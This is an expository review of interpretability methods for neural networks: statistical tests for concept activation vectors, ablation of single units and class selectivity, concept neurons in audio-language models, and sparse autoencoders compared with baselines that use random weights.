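The second failure can happen in any layer. Suppose a concept's scores have a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.10. With 10 runs, t is 0.03/(0.10/√10), or about 0.9, far from significant. With 500 runs, t is 6.7, highly significant, even though the concept's influence is just as small. The t-test is a valid test of whether the mean differs from 0.5, but a researcher needs to know whether the score is unusual for a direction in that layer.

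### Shuffling the labels

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, measured the t-test's false positive rate with two negative controls. Each control paired concepts with a class that seems unrelated to them, colours with aprons and textures with great white sharks. Every one of these concepts came out significant in five layers of GoogLeNet, a rate of 100%.

They replaced the t-test with a permutation test. To test the stripes concept, they contrast stripes with other textures such as dots and zigzags.

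1. Fit the "striped" CAV and record how far its score is from 0.5.
2. Shuffle the labels among the same pictures, so that "striped" now marks an arbitrary subset of them, and fit a new direction.
3. Repeat the shuffling, for example 500 times, and record how far each score is from 0.5.
4. Take as the p-value the share of shuffled directions whose scores are at least as far from 0.5 as the "striped" score.

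If the "striped" score is 0.9 and 60 of the 500 shuffled directions score at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, the p-value is 0.12. The null hypothesis is that the labels are interchangeable, so the test checks whether labelling these pictures by stripes gives a more extreme score than labelling them arbitrarily. If arbitrary directions in a layer tend to have extreme scores, the shuffled directions will too, and more shuffles will only make the p-value more precise.

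Pfau and colleagues also changed the score. Their method, Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV), takes a step of fixed size along the CAV and measures the change in the predicted probability of the class, instead of using the derivative. They then count the pictures in the class for which this change is zero or more. To separate the effects of the two changes, they tried both scores with three tests on the shark control. The third test compares the CAV with random vectors.

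| Test | Null hypothesis | False positives, TCAV score | False positives, RCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test | The mean score is 0.5 | 100% | 93% |
| Random vectors | The CAV is like a vector drawn at random | 80% | 40% |
| Shuffled labels | The concept labels are interchangeable | 60% | 13% |

These rates are not corrected for running many tests. With the Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter in proportion to the number of tests, RCAV with shuffled labels had no false positives on either control, while the t-test still had a false positive rate of 100%. The percentages are consistent with 15 tests (three textures in five layers), in which case 13% would be two false positives.

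The 60% in the bottom row shows that a better test does not fully fix the original score. Part of the reason may be that the controls were chosen by intuition. Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know the network's true sensitivity, and texture could plausibly help it tell a shark from the surrounding water. Another possible reason is that shuffling the labels, like the control tasks for probes, breaks the link with everything that accompanies stripes as well as with the stripes. Rejecting the null hypothesis therefore does not show that stripes themselves matter.

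The permutation test also can't detect sensitivity to any concept using the TCAV score in the last hidden layer. Every shuffled direction scores 0 or 1 there, so the p-value is always 1. This avoids false positives but makes the TCAV score useless in that layer. Pfau and colleagues note that scores become more extreme in layers closer to the output, so the problem seems to develop gradually.

### Sensitivity for individual pictures

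The RCAV score is also meant to measure how sensitive the prediction for a single picture is to a concept. To test this, Pfau and colleagues took pictures of lymph-node tissue, increased the contrast of the cancerous examples, and trained a network to detect cancer in the pictures. The network could therefore use contrast as a shortcut. They then changed each picture's contrast by 3% and took the resulting change in the prediction as the true sensitivity.

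Given two pictures, RCAV correctly identified the more sensitive one 92% of the time, and TCAV's derivative did so 45% of the time. In three later layers, RCAV reached 83–91% and TCAV 68–70%. On pictures of clothing with altered textures, RCAV reached 64% and TCAV 53%.

Pfau and colleagues' results for the tissue network cast doubt on their explanation that RCAV does better than TCAV because it accounts for curvature, which a derivative ignores. As they increased the step size from 0.1 to 1 and then to 10, the average effect grew tenfold each time, as expected from the derivative alone. Even with a step of 0.1, RCAV ordered 81% of pairs correctly. Some of the advantage probably comes from other differences between the methods. RCAV uses the predicted probability instead of the logit, and Pfau and colleagues computed TCAV's sensitivities as cosines, which discards the size of the gradient.

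### Comparing with random CAVs

Researchers can also test whether a concept's score differs from the scores of random CAVs, which they fit in the same way but to random pictures rather than pictures of a concept. Nicolson and colleagues use the mean score of a set of random CAVs as the null value, calculated separately for each layer.

In theory, the null value should be close to 0.5, because swapping the two sets of random pictures turns v into −v and reverses the sign of every sensitivity. Measuring the null value allows for exceptions, such as a layer in which many sensitivities are exactly zero. But if a test compares only the concept's mean score with the random CAVs' mean score, many refits can make a trivial difference statistically significant. Whether the concept's score is unusual depends on how widely the random CAVs' scores vary.

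Even a sound comparison with random CAVs can't show that a CAV represents only its own concept. Nicolson and colleagues tested this with their generated pictures of shapes, using the class "striped triangles". When colour and shape were independent, only the CAVs for stripes and triangles had high scores in several layers. When only triangles could be red, the "red" CAV had high scores too. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably did not use red, and that the score was high because the "red" and "triangle" CAVs were similar. This is likely but not certain, because red always indicated a triangle in those pictures, so a network could use it as extra evidence without making mistakes.

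The choice of layer also affects the answer. For the class "solid red squares", the "cross" CAV had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next. To measure how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues counted the layers in which a concept's score was above the null value:

consistency = |2 × (share of layers above the null − 0.5)|

The agreement score is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the influence, 0.5 if three out of four agree, and 0 if they are evenly split. The average was 0.84 for the generated pictures and 0.87 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The layers were evenly split in only 5.5% and 2.1% of cases, respectively. But 23% and 14% of cases scored 0.5 or less, so a researcher who tested a single layer could easily have reported the opposite influence from one who tested another layer.

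### Birds defined by a single part

Pahde and colleagues used cartoon birds to test whether TCAV detects an influence that must exist. They created ten classes, each defined by one part, such as a particular beak or pair of wings, and chose the other parts at random. An accurate network has to use the defining part, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. They measured this distance as |TCAV − 0.5|, and a distance of 0.5 is perfect.

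In the last convolutional layers of VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, CAVs fitted by the difference of means had a perfect result, while those from four kinds of linear classifier did not. For VGG16 and the class defined by wings, maps of the sensitivity at each position suggested that the classifier's CAV fell short because its direction included noise from elsewhere in the picture, which outweighed the positive sensitivity at the wings.

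In ResNet18, every method scored perfectly, although the same kind of map showed that the directions were poorly localised. This may be because, after its last block, a ResNet only averages the output over positions and takes a weighted sum. If Pahde and colleagues measured activations at the last block's output, the logit was a linear function of them, so any direction would have scored 0 or 1.

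The distance from 0.5 is also a lenient measure, because a score of 0 counts as perfect even though it means that a class's defining part lowers the output for that class. The experiment had no negative controls, so it tested only whether TCAV misses a real influence. The randomly chosen parts could have served as controls, but Pahde and colleagues do not report scores for them.

The test can report sensitivity to a concept even when the output cannot depend on it, as in a simple case with two units and a linear classifier. There, the direction given by the difference of means correctly had a sensitivity of zero, but the direction found by an SVM had a positive or negative sensitivity depending on the angle of unrelated noise. In a linear network, even a slight error of this kind moves the score to 0 or 1.

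### How much the scores vary between runs

Researchers who refit a CAV must choose how many random pictures to use and how many times to repeat the fit. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) prove, under mild assumptions, that when the concept examples are fixed, the variance of a CAV (the sum of the variances of its entries) falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Experiments on images, tables, text and combinations of images and text matched this result, with N between 10 and 300. The sensitivity of a single picture is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries, so its variance also falls as 1/N.

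In most settings, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as N grew, which Wenkmann and Garreau attribute to pictures with a sensitivity close to zero. If a picture's estimated sensitivity follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²/N, the chance that it is positive is Φ(μ√N/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

| Random pictures, N | True sensitivity 0 | True sensitivity 0.1σ |
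|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50% | 69% |
| 100 | 50% | 84% |
| 400 | 50% | 98% |

With more random pictures, the slightly positive picture almost always counts as positive, but the neutral one is still equally likely to count as positive or negative. Since the same CAV determines every picture's sign, many neutral pictures can change sign together.

Wenkmann and Garreau therefore advise researchers who need a stable direction, for example to correct a network, to use the difference of means and as many random pictures as possible. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the random pictures among several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

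This variance covers only one source of uncertainty. For the difference of means, a formula in Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, also covers the choice of concept pictures:

Cov(v) = Σ_random / N + Σ_concept / n

Here n is the number of concept pictures, and each Σ describes how much the activations vary within a set. If both sets vary equally and n is 50, increasing N from 50 to infinity only halves the variance. The other half comes from the choice of concept pictures, so refitting with the same pictures does not reveal it. This is also why 500 refits can make 50 arbitrary photographs look like a significant concept.

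### Replacing the yes-or-no vote

Dividing the random pictures among several runs makes the averaged score more stable, but it also makes real influences look closer to neutral. With 400 random pictures in a single run, the slightly positive picture in the table counts as positive 98% of the time. With four runs of 100, it counts as positive in 84% of runs on average, and with 16 runs of 25, in 69%.

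Schnoor and colleagues propose to fit one CAV to all the examples and replace each picture's yes-or-no vote with a smooth one:

α-TCAV = average over the class of Φ(αS(x))

A picture with zero sensitivity now contributes 0.5, and one with a large sensitivity contributes almost 0 or 1. A very large α gives back the original score, and a very small one gives 0.5 for everything. For a whole class, Schnoor and colleagues divide each sensitivity by its own standard error τ(x), which they calculate from the CAV's covariance, and use

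score = average over the class of Φ(κS(x)/τ(x)).

With κ = 1, each vote is the probability that the picture's true sensitivity is positive, if the errors are normally distributed and all values were equally plausible beforehand. If three pictures have estimated sensitivities of 3, 0.2 and −0.5 standard errors, the original votes are 1, 1 and 0, for a score of 0.67. The smooth votes are about 1.00, 0.58 and 0.31, for a score of 0.63. The scores are close, but the second picture now contributes 0.58 of a vote instead of a full one.

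With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same expected value as the average of s separate runs, and under the same model its variance is no larger. For a neutral concept and a single picture, the variance is about a third lower.

Schnoor and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds, using ten attributes, ten species and a ResNet-18 with a newly trained nonlinear final stage. They resampled the pictures for each CAV 250 times and compared the smooth scores with the original score and with the average of five runs. The smooth score that matches the average had the lowest variance of the four scores, and its mean stayed close to the mean of the five runs. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed. The variance of every score fell as the number of pictures grew, unlike in most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, but it generally fell more slowly than the variance of the CAV.

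α-TCAV has no null distribution of random or shuffled directions. With κ = 1, it estimates how many of a class's pictures truly have positive sensitivity along the direction that the CAV would approach with unlimited examples. Smooth votes reflect uncertainty about that direction, but a precisely estimated direction with no link to the concept can still score close to 0 or 1.

In the bird experiment, Schnoor and colleagues calculated a reference direction for each attribute in two ways. One compared all the pictures that had the attribute with all those that lacked it. The other made this comparison within each species and averaged the results, to make the direction depend less on which species tend to have the attribute. The share of pictures with positive sensitivity could differ considerably between the two, so the test result can depend heavily on which direction the CAV approaches. The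 version with κ = 1 agreed best with the first reference, and the version that matches the average of several runs generally agreed better with the second. For some of the smooth scores, the error relative to the second reference rose slightly with more pictures, as the CAV converged to a direction that partly reflected species.

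## Removing units to see whether the network uses them

In ablation, researchers remove a unit and measure how the network's output changes, whereas TCAV takes a small step along a direction. To remove the unit, they hold its activation at a fixed value for every input, usually zero or its average, and leave the rest of the network as it was.

### Matching a concept and affecting the output

If later layers ignore a wheel unit, removing it changes nothing, however well it matches its label.

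A unit can also affect a network's output without matching any concept. The mixed units from the earlier example, A = 0.71 × (wheel + face) and B = 0.71 × (wheel − face), both do this in a network whose output for "person present" is 0.71A − 0.71B.

| Picture | Output with both units | Output with A set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field | 0 | 0 |
| Parked bicycle | 0 | −0.5 |
| Portrait | 1 | 0.5 |
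| Cyclist | 1 | 0 |

Unit A takes the same value for wheels and faces, yet the network fails to detect the cyclist when the unit is removed. Removing it also causes wheels to lower the output, which they did not affect before. An ablation measures how the damaged network behaves, and that network may be sensitive to things that did not affect the intact one.

The choice of fixed value matters as well. If a unit outputs between 9 and 11 on every picture, setting it to zero removes what little information it carries, but also gives the next layer an input it never normally receives. Setting the unit to its average would avoid this. But in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that averages did more damage than zeros in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. This may be because a rectifier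 sets many units to zero on most pictures, which makes zero a more common value than the average. The paper's main experiments used zeros.

### Are class-selective units more important?

Morcos and colleagues tested whether a network depends most on the units that respond mainly to one class. They measured this with

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and one that responds only to cats scores 1.

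They then removed units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with the damage to the network's performance on test images. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later ones. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective units again did no more damage than removing others.

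Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that explaining networks by the inputs that most activate single units may be misleading. They cautioned that they had measured selectivity for the network's output classes, not for features that several classes share, such as wheels.

### Damage class by class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy does not show what single units do. They removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points.

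The two measures differ because overall accuracy is an average. With equally many test images per class,

overall drop = (sum of the drops in all 365 classes) / 365.

A 50-point drop in accuracy on one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by 50/365, or 0.14 points, and small gains in other classes can cancel even that. If removing another unit lowered accuracy by one point in every class, that unit would look about seven times as important.

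For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered at least one class's accuracy by over 10 percentage points. But picking the worst of 365 classes for each unit exaggerates the damage. Suppose that removing a unit changes whether the network is right on 10 of each class's 200 test images, with gains and losses equally likely. A class's accuracy would then typically change by 1.6 points, and the worst of the 365 classes would lose almost 5 points by chance.

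Comparing units with random directions deals with this problem, because the damage from removing either is measured on the worst-hit of 365 classes. To remove a random direction, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer at random, set one rotated coordinate to zero, and rotated back. In both AlexNet and a ResNet18, removing a unit generally did more damage to the worst-hit class than removing a random direction. The units were therefore more specialised than random directions in what they contributed, as well as in what they responded to.

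Zhou and colleagues confirmed the earlier result that removing selective units lowers overall accuracy less than removing unselective ones. But the more selective a unit was, the more its removal lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class. How well a unit matched a labelled concept also predicted this drop, though less strongly. They then trained a classifier to predict, from a unit's IoU with each of 1,198 concepts, which class its removal would affect most. On units from two networks that the classifier had not seen, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 0.3% for random guessing among the 365 classes. A unit's concept scores therefore give some information about what the network uses it for.

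### From ski resorts to painted trees

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. For each kind, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt performance on training images, then removed groups of units and measured the effect on other images. The four most important units for "ski resort" had labels for snow, mountains, houses and trees.

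| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Accuracy in the middle column weights ski resorts and other scenes equally, so guessing scores 50%. If the network hardly ever mistakes another scene for a ski resort, it recognises about 63% of ski resorts when intact and about 7% without the 20 units. Other classes gave similar results. Removing a class's 20 most important units reduced average accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points.

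A class depends on a small share of the layer's units, but the experiment is weaker evidence that the units' labels are correct. Bau and colleagues chose the units by how much damage removing them did, and looked at their labels afterwards. The "snow" unit may matter because it detects snow or because it detects large white areas. Removing it would do the same damage in either case, so ablation cannot distinguish these explanations.

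Their experiments on image generators come closer to testing a label, because they chose units by label and then looked for the predicted effect. They removed the 20 units that best matched trees from a network that generates pictures of churches. The area covered by trees fell by 53%, other objects changed little, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. They also forced 20 "door" units to high values at chosen places in the picture. Doors appeared on buildings, in a fitting size and style, but almost never in the sky or on a tree. The door units contribute to drawing doors, but their effect depends on the rest of the network's activity.

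### What redundancy hides

Removing 20 tree units still left almost half of the trees. Some of the remaining trees may come from units that match the label less closely. In a generator of kitchens, Bau and colleagues found large windows in many pictures for which the "window" unit had been inactive. *GAN Dissection* (2018), an earlier study of generators, reports a similar difference between objects. Removing 20 units erased most of the people or curtains from conference rooms but only shrank the tables and chairs.

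Redundancy can completely hide the effect of removing a unit. If two units both detect wheels and the next layer responds when either is active, removing only one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests units one at a time will wrongly conclude that the network uses neither.

Removing several units together can reveal effects that removing single units misses. Zhou and colleagues cumulatively removed the units whose removal most reduced accuracy on a class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five units and by over 40 after ten, while removing random units had almost no effect. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes another study from 2018 whose results matched those of Morcos and colleagues when it removed single units, but which found selectivity mildly beneficial when it removed several at once.

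No ablation of a finished network can show whether the network needed such units in the first place, because the other units learned to work alongside them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training. They minimised

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity,

so that a negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them.

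In a ResNet18 trained on small ImageNet pictures, lowering the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At a selectivity of 0.12, the network was as accurate as one trained normally. A ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2% in accuracy when selectivity fell to a twentieth of its usual level. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting tested.

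Training could satisfy the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the combinations with the highest selectivity. Overall, this maximum fell as the penalty grew stronger, so training had not just moved selectivity from units to combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum hardly changed, so those layers still had directions that responded mainly to one class, even though their units had become less selective.

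These networks show that class-selective units are not necessary for good accuracy. An ordinary network may still use the selective units it has, as the damage to bedrooms and waterfalls suggests. The penalty may also discourage some concept units. With ten classes, a unit that responds equally to cars and trucks and to nothing else has a selectivity of 0.8, so a good wheel detector would be penalised almost as much as a car detector. Selectivity may also matter more at some stages of training than at others. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that it is important for learning in the early epochs, or passes through the training data.

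### The effect of weaker activations

Labels usually come from the inputs that activate a unit most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect on the output comes from those inputs. They set each unit of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded the effect on each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures, averaging the changes in accuracy and in loss. They added up the sizes of these effects, starting with the pictures that activated the unit most. The last column below divides each group's share of the effect by its share of the pictures.

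| Most activating pictures | Share of the unit's total effect | Effect per picture, relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.26% | 8.6 times |
| 100 | 1.5% | 7.6 times |
| 1,000 | 10% | 5.1 times |
| 5,000 | 31% | 3.1 times |
| 25,000 | 77% | 1.5 times |

The top pictures individually matter more than the others, but there are so few of them that a label written from the top 15 describes only about 0.25% of what the unit does. The rest can be quite different. For example, one unit in the network's last block responded to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones.

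Setting units to zero probably overstates the contribution of weak activations. A unit that output 0.5 on every picture would carry no information, but removing it could still change the network's output on all of them. To avoid this problem, Oikarinen and Weng also replaced a unit's activations with values predicted from its label, and compared the change in loss with the change from using the unit's average activation. A score of 1 means the predictions work as well as the real activations, and 0 means they work no better than the average. Network Dissection's labels scored 0.017. Descriptions that combined up to ten weighted concepts, fitted to the whole range of activations, scored 0.073. Some of the shortfall may come from the model that made the predictions, but Oikarinen and Weng believe much of it arises because the units have no simple explanation.

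### Random sets of neurons as a control

Removing enough neurons will damage any network, so an ablation needs a comparison. *GAN Dissection* compared removing units it linked to visual errors with removing random units. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) makes this comparison more thoroughly in three language models that accept sound. The researchers looked for neurons tied to 24 labels in four tasks: identifying animals, emotions, spoken languages and whether a speaker is male or female. For a label such as "angry", they kept neurons that were unusually active both for angry voices and for sentences such as "The speaker feels angry."

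Lin and colleagues first set growing numbers of a task's concept neurons to zero until accuracy fell by more than 10% and stayed down. In the model Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion recognition reached this point after 1,618 of about 530,000 neurons were zeroed, while the other three tasks did not reach it until 71,812 were. The task whose neurons were zeroed reached this point before the others in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. When they resampled the test questions, nine of these ten results held in at least 90% of the resamples and the tenth in only 39%. On the emotion task, random sets of neurons had to be much larger to lower accuracy by a similar amount.

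Their second test tried to put a concept in. While a model listened to a recording with a different label, they shifted the neurons for "happy" by the difference between the two labels' average activations on text, multiplied by a chosen strength. They counted how often the model then answered "happy", and repeated this with five random sets containing the same number of neurons. After rescaling these rates, they computed

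t = (x − m) / (s√(1 + 1/5)),

where x is the result for the concept neurons, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation for the random sets.

Unlike the t-test for TCAV scores, this test checks whether the concept neurons would be unusual as one more random set. With five random sets, the result for the concept neurons must be about 2.3 standard deviations above the random sets' mean to pass at the 5% level, before correcting for the 72 combinations of model and label tested.

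| Model | Labels that passed |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 18 of 24 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 17 of 24 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 7 of 24 |

In one of the clearest cases, Qwen2.5-Omni answered "happy" for every silent recording after the change. It gave that answer for 20% of them without the change and 45% with the best random set.

Both failures in the removal test, on animals and languages, also occurred in DeSTA2.5-Audio. The model receives a written transcript whenever it detects speech, so it can often identify the language from the transcript even if the neurons that respond to the sound are disabled. This is another case of redundancy, but it can't explain the result for animals, because their recordings almost never produced a transcript.

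A random set with the same number of neurons can still differ from the concept neurons in other ways. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the emotion neurons were concentrated in later layers, where changes might affect the answer more. Lin and colleagues therefore drew new random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer, and the concept neurons' lead hardly changed. But the concept neurons were selected for being unusually active on text about their label, so the text-based shift probably still moves them much further than it moves random neurons. Shifting random sets by the same total amount would show how much of the lead is due to the choice of neurons.

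## Comparing language-model features with random and untrained baselines

Lin and colleagues had to disable more than 1,600 neurons before one language model became clearly worse at recognising emotions. This may be partly because a neuron in a language model seldom represents only one concept. Many researchers therefore now study the directions that sparse autoencoders learn instead of neurons, and judge these directions partly by how well a second language model can label them. Random directions and untrained models can also score well on such tests, though on some measures they score much lower than the headline results suggest.

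### Why one neuron can have several labels

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector of activations for each token. The apparent meaning of a coordinate in that vector can depend on which texts researchers search. In one experiment, annotators gave a single coordinate three confident but incompatible descriptions, each from a different collection of texts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate across four collections. They also found patterns for random directions about as often as for coordinates.

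The superposition hypothesis offers one explanation for polysemantic units. If a layer encodes more features than it has units, some features must share units. Suppose a layer has two units but encodes three features: French text, computer code and legal language. The directions (0.5, 0.87), (−1, 0) and (0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart, can represent these features. The last three columns show the layer's value along each feature's direction.

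| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | French | Code | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Code | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Legal | 0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| French and legal | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 1 has the same value for French text and for legal language, so it is polysemantic. The directions still identify the features correctly if only one or two are present, because only those features have values above zero. When all three are present, they cancel out and the layer outputs nothing. Superposition is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

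The units that mixed wheels and faces in the earlier examples were also polysemantic, but rotating the axes would have given each concept its own unit. No rotation can do that when two units represent three features, as in superposition. Polysemantic units are therefore not proof of superposition, and they can occur even in a network with random weights.

### Labels written by a language model

A large model has too many units for people to label by hand. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI proposed using another language model to label them, a method that Heap, Lawson and colleagues describe in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The labelling model reads texts that activate a neuron and writes an explanation. A model then uses only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the score depends on how well the predictions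 correlate with the real activations.

Predicting every activation takes a lot of compute, so later researchers mostly ask the model yes-or-no questions. In "detection", the model is given a label and several texts, and predicts which texts activate the unit. In "fuzzing", researchers mark some tokens in each text, and the model predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the unit.

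Activating texts are usually far more common in these tests than in ordinary text, which hides the base-rate problem that affected the "snowy mountain" neuron. If half of the test texts activate a unit, a label that fits 90% of those and 10% of the others will score 90%. But if only 1% of ordinary texts activate the unit, only about 8% of the texts that fit the label will do so. A high score shows that the label is related to the unit, but someone who treats the label as a definition could be badly wrong.

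### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to undo superposition by finding the directions that the layer combines. It approximates an activation vector h as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each d is a learned direction and b is a constant vector. The weights z are the activations of the SAE's latents, and most of them are zero for any given token. An encoder computes them from h by taking weighted sums and setting most of the results to zero, and a decoder holds the directions and adds them up. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping few latents active, either by penalising large activations,

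loss = ‖h − reconstruction‖² + λ(z₁ + … + z_m),

or by allowing only a fixed number of latents to be active (a TopK SAE). BatchTopK, a common variant, fixes the average number over a batch of tokens instead.

One of the SAEs discussed below has 73,728 latents for a layer with 2,304 coordinates. About 160 latents are active for each token, so the average latent is active on 0.2% of tokens. Researchers measure reconstruction quality by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always using the average activation vector.

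Nothing in this training refers to human concepts. If the layer adds up a few features at a time, and those features happen to match words people have, the latents could match those words too. Researchers label the latents afterwards, usually with the automatic methods above.

### Labels for an untrained model

Heap and colleagues tested whether good labels depend on anything the language model has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. One version used Pythia's weights from before any training. They made another by replacing every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and a third in the same way, except that they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model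 to label 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE and to take the fuzzing test.

In the larger models, labels scored about as well with random weights as with trained ones, but in the smaller models they scored worse with random weights. Reconstruction scores were broadly similar for random and trained weights.

A control experiment by Heap and colleagues helps to explain this. They kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, so "Tuesday" never had the same vector twice. The labels then scored close to chance. The labels for random models must therefore depend on each token having a consistent vector at the input. Given that consistency, a network with random weights computes much the same thing each time it processes "Tuesday", so a latent can respond to "Tuesday" and get an accurate label.

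Sparse structure in the input can also survive random layers. If the input is h = Dz, where z is a sparse list of features and D holds their directions, multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wh = (WD)z.

Weighted sums change the directions of the features but not the features themselves or their activations. This argument does not cover rectifiers. Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data and word vectors through a small random network with rectifiers, and SAEs needed fewer active latents to reconstruct the output than the input. The same happened with pure noise, so random layers may add some apparent structure. Heap and colleagues leave open how much each effect contributes.

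The latents did differ in how abstract they were. To measure this, Heap and colleagues took the texts that most activated a latent and computed the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0 if a latent responds only to "Tuesday" and 3 if it responds equally to eight different tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth. In the random models, it stayed lower, so most latents responded to one token or a few. High entropy is not enough to show that a latent is abstract, because it was consistently high in the control, where latents responded to nothing in particular. A latent whose label predicts its activations well and covers many different tokens is better evidence that training has grouped words by meaning.

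### Where training makes a difference

Heap and colleagues cite two other comparisons that found clear effects of training. In a 2023 study of single-layer transformers, automatic label scores separated trained from random weights well. In a 2024 study of models given chess games as input, SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

They explain the chess result by arguing that words already mark out many concepts in text. A rare word such as "serendipitous" corresponds to a rare concept, so a latent that responds to the word also matches the concept. No single move in a chess record corresponds to a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. To detect a fork, a model has to combine moves into a position, which random weights are unlikely to do. Chess is therefore a better test of whether an SAE has found something the model computes.

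Concepts that group different words also depend on training. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for small groups of a model's coordinates that respond to words with related meanings.

| Model | Average score, random weights | Average score, trained | Random-weight candidates scoring 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0 of 175 |
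| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.84 | 11 of 175 |

Guessing would score 0.5. Searching the random models without using labels produced only one candidate in 600 attempts, a group of five coordinates that responded to "widely", "itched" and "installed". This is consistent with Heap and colleagues' results, because a random network can respond consistently to one word but has no way to learn that two different words mean similar things.

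Researchers can also retrain an SAE from a different random start and check whether the same latents recur. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), latents for a GPT-2 model with random weights again got high label scores but did not recur across runs. However, latents for trained models often fail this test too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites an earlier finding that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts share only about 30% of their features.

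The geometry of a dictionary may also be a sign of training. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) measures how unevenly a dictionary's directions cover the layer's space. It compares SAEs trained on SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, with SAEs trained the same way on a copy of the model with random weights. In all ten layers, the random model's dictionaries were close to the evenness expected by chance, and the trained model's were less even. Only one pair of models was available, and uneven coverage doesn't show what a direction means.

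### Recovering features that are known in advance

We don't know the true features of a real model, so nobody can check directly whether an SAE has found them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and summed about 20 of them for each sample. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, and looked for the latent closest to each true direction.

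When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three kinds of SAE recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. With BatchTopK, for example, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent whose cosine similarity to them was above 0.8.

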